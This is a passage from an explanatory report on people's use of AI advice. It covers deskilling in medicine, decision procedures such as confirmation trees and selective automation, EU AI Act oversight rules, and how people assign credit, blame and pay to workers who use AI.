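| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their combined detection rate stayed above its starting level afterwards, mainly because three doctors who had found fewer polyps than the others from the start each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times those before AI, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway.

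This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be what the Polish doctors missed. And AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. If they weren't paying much attention to the tool, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

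The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. It could also have missed a modest lasting effect on the less experienced doctors, because three of them did so few colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection didn't decline over three years after a clinic introduced AI. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could have hidden a harmful effect. Clinics and researchers would learn more from a trial that randomly gave AI to some doctors and not others, then tested everyone without it.

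The best evidence of a lost skill comes from outside medicine and doesn't involve AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Bainbridge worried about this kind of loss through lack of practice, which here took years rather than months.

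### Losing a skill, never learning it, or no longer needing it

The same article reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers who used AI had learned less from the task but hadn't lost anything they knew before, although the article's subtitle cites the trial as evidence that AI "degrades the abilities" of engineers.

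Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, calls this "never-skilling" in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025). It may be harder to notice than deskilling, because a trainee who never acquired a skill has no earlier performance to compare against. Experienced staff can also recover forgotten skills through practice, while a trainee would have to learn them from the beginning.

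Using AI in training doesn't necessarily prevent learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors trained without it. They compared only six doctors, so the difference may reflect the individual doctors rather than their training. Still, what people learn may depend on which part of the task the machine does. A tool that marks a growth shows a trainee what to look for but leaves her to examine it, whereas a chatbot that writes the code can leave an engineer with nothing to work out.

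Some skills become less useful over time. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen, so the skill the younger surgeons lacked is needed less often.

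In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth reports that Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, thinks AI is different because it needs long-term human oversight. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can get worse as the world changes. Someone has to notice the decline, which is difficult for people who can no longer do the task themselves.

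Whether a hospital can let staff lose a skill therefore depends on what it still needs them to do. A small decline in their unaided performance does little harm if they only take over when the machine is unavailable and this almost never happens, but it matters every day if they have to check every output. In the checking model, losing skill raises *c* because errors become harder to catch. If *c* doubles, a person checking the 90% machine catches 20% of its errors instead of 40%, and uncaught errors rise from 6% of cases to 8%.

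## Which decision procedures improve the use of machine advice

If an organisation can't train people to recognise a machine's mistakes, it can still change when they see the machine's answers and which cases they decide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one such change by reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting rearrest.

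The AI was right in 77% of cases. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people usually kept their own answer. They adopted the advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

In the 100-question example, the person alone gets 70 right and the machine gets 80. They disagree on 38 questions, of which the machine gets 24 right and the person 14. At Berger's rates, she adopts about 8 of the 24 pieces of good advice and rejects about 11 of the 14 pieces of bad advice. Together with the 56 questions both had right, that gives her a score of about 75, which is better than her 70 alone but worse than the machine's 80.

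The 34% figure is probably a little low. For six datasets, Berger and colleagues had the same people's judgements with and without advice. For the other four, different people had worked with and without it, so the researchers inferred adoption rates by comparing the groups. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers entered an adoption rate of zero, although nobody had an opposing view to give up.

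### Why chatbot users seem to do the opposite

Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers accepted 93% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, behaviour the researchers called cognitive surrender. These results differ from Berger and colleagues' partly because Berger and colleagues counted only advice that contradicted a participant's judgement, while Shaw and Nave counted every answer participants saw, including those they would have reached anyway.

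To estimate how much this matters, suppose the chatbot users would have solved 46% of the puzzles on their own, as people working alone did. Suppose also that all their mistakes would have matched the chatbot's wrong answers, and that they adopted contradicting advice at Berger's rates. They would then have ended up with the chatbot's answer about 64% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The real figures are much higher, so something else must have made them more willing to accept its answers.

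One likely cause is the order of events. Many chatbot users ask before they have formed a view, and they may ask because they are stuck. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. They agreed with the AI's verdict more often when they had asked to see it than when it always appeared with the photographs. They agreed less often when they saw it only after giving an answer that contradicted it.

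The tasks also differ. A chatbot's solution to a short puzzle comes with reasoning that sounds complete, whereas a one-word verdict on a skin lesion gives a dermatologist no reason to abandon her own impression. We can't tell how much the order and the task each contribute without an experiment that varies both.

### The confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's influence.

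If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the tree gets about 83 of the 100 questions right.

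In the ten datasets, tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. At these rates, the tree gets about 80 questions right. The table compares the options.

| Procedure | Right machine answers chosen in disagreements | Wrong machine answers chosen in disagreements | Correct decisions | Second opinions needed |
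|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | 0% | 70 | 0 |
| Advice, at Berger's rates | 34% | 20% | 75 | 0 |
| Tree, at Berger's rates | 71% | 53% | 80 | 38 |
| Machine alone | 100% | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| Tree, independent errors | 70% | 30% | 83 | 38 |

The tree's gain of about four points over advice is close to the pooled gain of 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues report. The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. But it needs more labour. In the example, 38 second opinions produce about four more correct decisions, or one for every nine opinions. Across the datasets, the tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

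Using a second person may also be no more accurate than following the machine alone. In Berger's pooled figures, people and the AI disagreed in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. Tiebreakers at the observed rates would also get about 21 right, so always following the AI would have done as well on average without them. The tree is more attractive where the law requires a person to approve each decision, or where people are as accurate as the AI. For one set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the tree needed few tiebreakers.

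The tree is also worse than advice at catching the AI's mistakes. Its accuracy was about 12 points lower than that of people with advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points higher when the AI was right. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. If an AI's rare mistakes are far more harmful than the mistakes people make by ignoring it, advice could be the better choice. Neither the tiebreaker nor advice helps much when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, as they do on 6 of the 100 questions.

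How much a tiebreaker helps depends on the tiebreaker's ability. In the studies that tested the same people with and without advice, less able people gained 17 points over advice when the tiebreaker came from the most able third, but lost a point when the tiebreaker came from the least able third. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

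The simulated tree paired existing human judgements, so none of the tiebreakers knew they were settling a dispute. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and a machine disagreed on every case she sees might take more care, or might try to guess what the machine said.

### Telling good advice from bad

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well people distinguish right advice from wrong from how willing they are to accept advice in general. Let HR be the share of right advice that a person adopts when it contradicts her, and FAR the share of wrong advice. Her discrimination is

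*d*′ = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of zero.

The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.43. The same calculation for the tiebreaker's choices gives 0.48, which is hardly better. On these averages, then, the tree improved decisions mainly by following the AI more often.

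Making a person more willing to accept advice can improve her decisions only to a limited extent. If the *d*′ of the person in the example stays at 0.43, she does best by adopting about 93% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong, which gives her just over 80 correct decisions, barely more than the machine. To reach 85, she has to get better at telling right advice from wrong, for instance by adopting 80% of the right advice while rejecting 70% of the wrong.

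### Explanations and split advice

An explanation might help people see when a machine is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only this advice. A second also saw an explanation, and a third also saw two further verdicts, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. A fourth group saw all of this.

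Participants who saw only the overall verdict judged 61.8% of the prices correctly, and those who saw everything judged 66.9% correctly. The additional information made participants more likely to follow right advice (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Simply becoming more willing to agree would have had almost the same effect. Both groups would have done better by following every verdict.

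Showing participants the AI's two partial verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, participants overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were not shown. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its partial verdicts agreed. Participants may have taken the verdicts for independent opinions, although both came from the same model.

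In ordinary use, disagreement between two such verdicts might be a sign of error, and people could learn to use that sign if they received feedback. These participants received no feedback. Each also saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in discrimination.

The explanations alone did less harm than the split verdicts. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a small drop that may be due to chance. Berger and colleagues also found that people did not consistently get better at telling right advice from wrong across 16 sets of results in which an AI explained its advice. Expert dermatologists, for example, did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. The confirmation tree was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and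 less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could detect only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. A link to a court decision, for example, lets a lawyer check a chatbot's summary of it. Most of the explanations in these experiments described how the AI had reached its answer but gave people no new way to check it.

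### Delayed and selective advice

People who see a machine's answer too early may never form their own. Kokje and colleagues tested three ways of withholding information, using an AI that judged 92.5% of face pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it in about 27% of cases and were no more accurate overall than when it always appeared. Without the verdict, they were more accurate when it was wrong but less accurate when it was right. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for the AI's similarity score for the faces. They seem to have asked mostly when they already doubted the verdict, and they then followed the verdict less often, even when it was right.

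In the third, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all cases.

| Error | Verdict always visible | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person accepted a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9% |
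| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Showing the verdict only after disagreement reduced the first two kinds of error but gave no warning to people who had made the same mistake as the AI. Overall, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often than when the verdict was always visible, though the difference in the total isn't statistically significant.

When the AI's verdict contradicted their own answer, participants adopted about 59% of the right verdicts and 16% of the wrong ones, according to a calculation from the published figures. Berger's pooled rates imply a much weaker ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants may have done better because they could compare the two faces again when the AI disagreed, whereas someone who has misjudged a defendant's risk of rearrest has nothing further to look at. The delay in showing the verdict may not have helped, because we don't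 know what the people who saw the verdict immediately would have answered without seeing it.

### Warnings and prompts to think

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a simpler remedy. In the first experiment, 175 students classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave a recommendation for each picture and was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. The researchers told some students that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure.

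Students who heard no accuracy figure followed wrong recommendations more often as the task went on. By the second half of the assisted task, they made significantly more errors on the pictures with wrong recommendations than students who had heard that 20% of the advice was wrong. Students who had heard that 80% was correct fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group. Saying "20% wrong" rather than "80% correct" may make a difference, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

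The students who were given no error rate for the AI noticed that it made mistakes but still followed it. Afterwards, they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of either other group, so ignorance of the error rate wasn't the main problem.

In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also helped. But in a third, people with the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI. The main results cover only pictures the AI got wrong, so they don't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice. A warning that gives only an overall error rate doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt. It may still help people tell good advice from bad if it leads them to look at each picture more carefully.

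Designers can also use what researchers call cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but required more effort. Overreliance could fall because people get better at telling good advice from bad, or because they become less willing to accept advice in general. In many of Berger's datasets, people had already made an unaided judgement, and they rejected most of the good advice that contradicted it. So asking people to think first may help when they tend to accept too much advice, as chatbot users do, but do harm when they already accept too little.

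### Attention signals in chess

A machine can also flag a decision as important without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, and they call a recommendation an action signal. They had about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, play full games. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important, and in the rest the players had no help.

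Players who received an action signal, which showed them the best move, played better on that move but made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less at first, but players also did better on the following moves. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players benefited less from them.

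Poulidis and colleagues think that receiving the move disrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Alternatively, the best move may have led to a position the player would never have chosen and didn't understand. A doctor who follows a recommended treatment could have the same difficulty when the patient reacts in a way she didn't expect. Knowing the plan behind the recommendation might then help her, but a reminder to concentrate wouldn't.

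An attention signal gives no recommendation to accept or reject, so its value depends on the person's own skill and on whether the machine flags the right moments, not on her ability to tell good advice from bad. The chess AI was extremely reliable. If a less reliable system failed to flag a critical decision, a person who had learned to concentrate only when prompted might miss it, as the students in Skitka's study missed the events their aid didn't announce.

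### Choosing which cases to automate

All these procedures apply the same rule to every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to decide which cases a machine should handle alone and how much of its assessment people should see in the rest.

The method needs an AI with calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true. The designer then measures *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people judge correctly when they see the probability *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

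Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and would be right 95% of the time on its own. If people who see this figure are right only 88% of the time, because they sometimes prefer their own hunch, the designer should automate such cases. If the AI gives a 55% chance instead, it would be right only 55% of the time on its own, so people should decide if they are right 70% of the time.

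The same curve shows whether to disclose the probabilities. Suppose half the remaining statements have a probability of 30% and the other half 70%, and people who see either figure are right 74% of the time. The designer could instead label all of these statements 50%. If people who see 50% are right only 70% of the time, disclosure is better. If precise figures made people so lazy that the two accuracy rates were reversed, disclosure would be worse. Full disclosure is best when *V* is convex.

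With this method, the designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. Overconfidence, laziness and distrust all affect *V*, so measuring *V* is enough. But this works only if people respond to a given probability in the same way under every policy. Someone who knows she receives only difficult cases might read "50%" differently from someone who receives every case.

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* in an online experiment where people checked factual statements with help from GPT-4o, then tested five policies on new judgements. Their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to assess eight claims under each policy. Every policy's measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction, so the assumption about *V* seems to have held well enough for this task.

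The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probabilities. Hiding the probabilities there made no detectable difference. Almost all the benefit of using both people and the AI came from dividing the cases between them. Showing the probabilities did help when people had to decide every case, and a simple signal such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" worked about as well as an exact figure.

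Participants underreacted to the AI mainly because they were too confident in their own evidence. They gave the AI's predictions roughly the right weight, unlike the radiologists, who underweighted them. If this is right, telling fact-checkers how accurate the AI is may help less than showing them how often they themselves are wrong.

The method leaves out procedures that collect a person's judgement first, such as the confirmation tree. But Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of the best possible combination of the AI's predictions and people's own assessments. Their policy came close to that accuracy, so more elaborate procedures could have improved on it only slightly in this experiment.

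They also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would give people a much smaller share of the cases than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial one, and would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything. The calculation counts only correct answers, so if people's time costs anything, full automation would probably be preferable for this task. However, untrained people checking statements online may have little private information, so this conclusion may not hold for doctors or loan officers.

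### Separate roles for doctors and machines

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol recommend a similar division of labour in radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their editorial, which argues that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. They propose three arrangements:

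- The AI works first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist works first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the remainder.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers dividing cases between AI and doctors the most promising arrangement. A hospital could use different arrangements at different times. For example, AI could review chest X-rays first overnight, and doctors could review them first when teaching trainees.

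Separating the roles prevents some bad reliance, because a radiologist can't defer to a diagnosis she never sees, but it also removes chances to catch errors. If an AI clears a scan as normal and no radiologist looks at it, nobody will notice a missed cancer until the patient becomes ill. A radiologist who reads a summary prepared by the AI is still relying on a machine output, even though it looks like background information. If the summary leaves out a symptom that would have changed the diagnosis, she would have no reason to look for it.

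The strongest argument for the proposal is that radiologists who use AI often do worse than they could. That is a reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that any of the three arrangements works better in a hospital. Rajpurkar and Topol accept this and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A hospital or employer may not be free to choose the most accurate procedure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls "automation bias", and to disregard or override that output.

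The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Whether this kind of oversight works is disputed. Ben Green, who ran one of the criminal-justice experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that people generally can't do what such laws expect of them, and that requiring human review can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* adds that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or specify the skills an overseer needs.

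Berger and colleagues give the usual reason for keeping people involved: a person can bear legal and ethical responsibility and an algorithm can't. Jovchevski and colleagues think a person needs to weigh the reasons for some decisions. Both arguments could justify human review even if it made decisions no more accurate. But a regulator who relies on review to prevent errors needs evidence that reviewers catch them, and knowing about automation bias doesn't ensure that they will. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions from their automated aid after learning about the bias, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

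Article 14 specifies a procedure for one use, remote biometric identification. When a system identifies someone from data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each reviewer confirms 80% of correct matches and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would confirm only 4% of the false matches, but they would also reject 36% of the correct ones. That may be worthwhile when a false match could lead to an arrest. In practice, two people comparing the same similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so they would confirm more than 4% of the false matches.

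## How people assign credit and blame for machine-assisted work

If two reviewers confirm a false match from a facial recognition system and the police arrest the wrong man, people will ask who is to blame. When machine-assisted work goes well, they argue about credit and pay. These arguments often mix up four questions: who caused the result, who deserves praise, who gets paid, and who is accountable for any harm.

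Suppose a chatbot writes nearly all of a market report and an analyst corrects one figure that would have misled the client. If anyone deserves praise, it is the analyst, though her employer collects the fee. If another figure turns out to be wrong, the client will complain to the employer, who may then blame the analyst.

Even when no AI is involved, people don't base credit only on how much each person contributed to the result. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues use earlier experiments about a fictional game show in which two contestants lift a box together. Suppose a strong contestant uses 30% of his strength and a weak one uses all of hers, and they lift with equal force. People gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who tried harder, and effort also best explained how people handed out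 bonuses. GPT-4 and two related models mostly based credit on force, so they treated the contestants alike. If people judge AI-assisted work as they judged the contestants, a worker who gets the same result with less effort would probably get less credit.

### Sharing credit with an AI

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 IBM employees to imagine writing a text for work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for about half of them and a colleague for the rest. For each of 17 contributions the partner might make, participants chose how to divide the credit. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

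| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the full text (question about amount) | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Writes the complete text when asked (question about initiative) | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

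Contributions to content earned more credit than improvements to form, and longer contributions earned more than shorter ones. The AI got significantly less credit than a colleague for 11 of the 17 contributions and significantly more for none. For six of them, its average score put it a whole level lower, for example at secondary instead of equal authorship when the two partners wrote equal amounts. (The article counts seven, but in one of those the AI ranked higher.)

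The fifth and sixth rows describe almost the same situation, and the average answers differ by about 0.2, so small differences in the table mean little. But the AI's score rose significantly, by 0.63, when it wrote the text unasked. Participants seem to have treated asking an AI for a text as part of the writing. One said he gave the human slightly more weight because someone has to construct the prompt and choose the model. Others mentioned human effort or the need for someone to take responsibility. Another thought that attribution exists to decide who gets paid, so a machine doesn't need to be credited.

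These participants were dividing credit between themselves and a partner, so they kept more if they gave the AI less. In a study of postcards by Draxler and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, people were less likely to declare help from an AI than from another person, even though they didn't consider themselves authors of the AI's text.

### Credit and blame from outsiders

People are less generous when they judge someone else. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional blogger. Robin produces a post with a standard chatbot, with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing, or by hand using information from the internet. In every version, Robin skims the post and publishes it. Some participants read that the post was useful and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin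 deserved. Others read that it was full of harmful disinformation and rated how much blame Robin deserved.

The table shows differences in points, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones. Singapore's comparisons with the no-AI condition are missing because a programming error spoiled that condition there.

| Country | Credit: standard AI against no AI | Credit: personalised against standard AI | Blame: standard AI against no AI | Blame: personalised against standard AI |
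|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | – | +17.6* | – | +3.7 |

Participants gave Robin 12 to 25 points less credit when Robin used a standard chatbot, but they didn't assign significantly less blame in any country, and in Britain they assigned more. Earp and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry, because people need effort or skill to earn praise but can deserve blame just for being careless. Using the personalised model instead restored most of the lost credit in Britain and America. In China, the credit for using it was between the credit for using the standard chatbot and for using none, and didn't differ significantly from either. Blame differed significantly between the two models only in China, and that difference was no longer significant after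 the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to technology and experience with chatbots.

Robin was careless in every version, so the experiment can't show how much people would blame a user who checked the post thoroughly but still published an error.

Together, the two studies suggest how disputes over credit arise at work. A writer may keep more of the credit for herself because she worked with a machine rather than a person, while her manager may give her less for the same reason. But the studies used different scales and imaginary cases, so we can't calculate how far apart the writer and manager would be.

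### Competence, pay and trust

People make similar judgements about workers. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, concluded that AI can raise productivity but makes others think less of the people who use it. In one of their experiments, described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from an AI, a coworker or no one. Participants rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups.

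The penalty also appears when everyone judges the same work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, gave reviewers identical code and told only some of them that an engineer had written it with AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. They did so both in hypothetical cases and when paying real gig workers, and differences in how they judged the quality of the work didn't explain it. The project consists of the researchers' own studies, although The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes it as a meta-analysis of how managers behave. Managers with budgets and contracts may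 not behave as the participants did.

Some people will pay to reduce an AI user's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in pictures for a bonus of up to £1. Some could press a button to see a chatbot's answer, which was always correct. A representative sample of 491 British adults then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people who had answered everything correctly. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of a bonus. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the chatbot for every picture.

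People in similar games sometimes destroy money for no apparent reason, so AI use probably didn't cause all of the destruction here. But the destruction rose steadily with the number of pictures on which someone had used the chatbot. Nobody had cheated by using it, since the experimenters had offered the button openly. Each participant also made a decision for every level of use, from none to all five pictures, which must have drawn attention to AI use.

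Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when a professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust also fell among people who liked technology, but by less.

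In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news readers, disclosing machine assistance reduced trust only when the disclosure was detailed. A one-line notice did not measurably reduce it. About two-thirds of the readers still said they preferred the detailed version.

### The incentive to hide AI use

A worker who expects a penalty for disclosing AI use can stay silent, but Schilke and Reimann also found that being exposed by someone else reduces trust more than admitting it. Suppose disclosure would lower a client's trust by 20% and exposure would lower it by 30%. Silence then preserves more trust on average if the chance of exposure is below two-thirds, as it is for most people who polish an email with a chatbot.

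When many people don't disclose their AI use, those who truthfully say they worked unaided may also have trouble getting full credit. In the emoji experiment, participants destroyed more of the bonus when someone claimed not to have used the chatbot than when they could see that the person hadn't used it. They evidently suspected some of the claims were false.

If workers can't hide their use of AI, they may use it less, even when it helps them. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would rate the workers afterwards, and 30% would get another job at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist would see only each worker's accuracy. In another group, the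 specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers who knew that the specialist would see their switches changed their answer to match the AI's in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing when to switch. Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same AI-assisted task, so they had no obvious reason to switch less often. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records didn't help either.

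Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate other workers, and paid each rater according to how accurate their matched worker turned out to be. The raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. This made sense if frequent switchers tended to do worse in the next job, but otherwise the raters were giving up money.

Almog also let workers choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When workers learned that the feedback would reveal their AI use, the share choosing confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They apparently feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy. This may help explain why professionals override good advice. A radiologist who always agrees with the program may worry that her colleagues will think she is unnecessary.

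### Does lower pay reflect lower effort?

Kim and colleagues found that perceived effort helps to explain why people pay AI users less. An employer might think the lower pay is fair. If AI lets someone finish ten hours' work in two, the employer could reasonably object to paying for ten.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. Help from a coworker also saves effort, yet participants in the experiment by Reif and colleagues judged people less harshly for it than for help from AI. Robin did no more work with the personalised model than with the standard one, but got more credit in three of the four countries. Participants seem to have counted the earlier writing the model was trained on. Kim and colleagues found that it also matters whether the worker is the source of the main idea or creative contribution, which they call agency. Workers who kept control of the core task recovered most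 of the lost pay.

How people judge AI use also depends on what the task means to them. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people who use AI for tasks that bind us to others risk seeming to care less, while using it for code or schedules attracts far less criticism. The results from the engineers suggest that using AI for code can also draw criticism.

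The argument is also weaker when a client pays for a result. Someone who buys a logo for a fixed price gets the same logo whether it took an hour or a week. AI may eventually make logos cheaper for everyone by letting designers produce more, but that is different from paying one designer less than another for equally good work.

Observers can also misjudge how much effort a person put in. The Next Web relays one employee's account of a woman who spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI. Although this is only one account, it shows how easily people can overlook someone's work when AI use is disclosed. When someone fixes a chatbot's output, the improved document may be the only evidence of their work. Observers can't fairly reduce a person's credit for saved effort without knowing how much effort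 the person saved.

### The moral crumple zone

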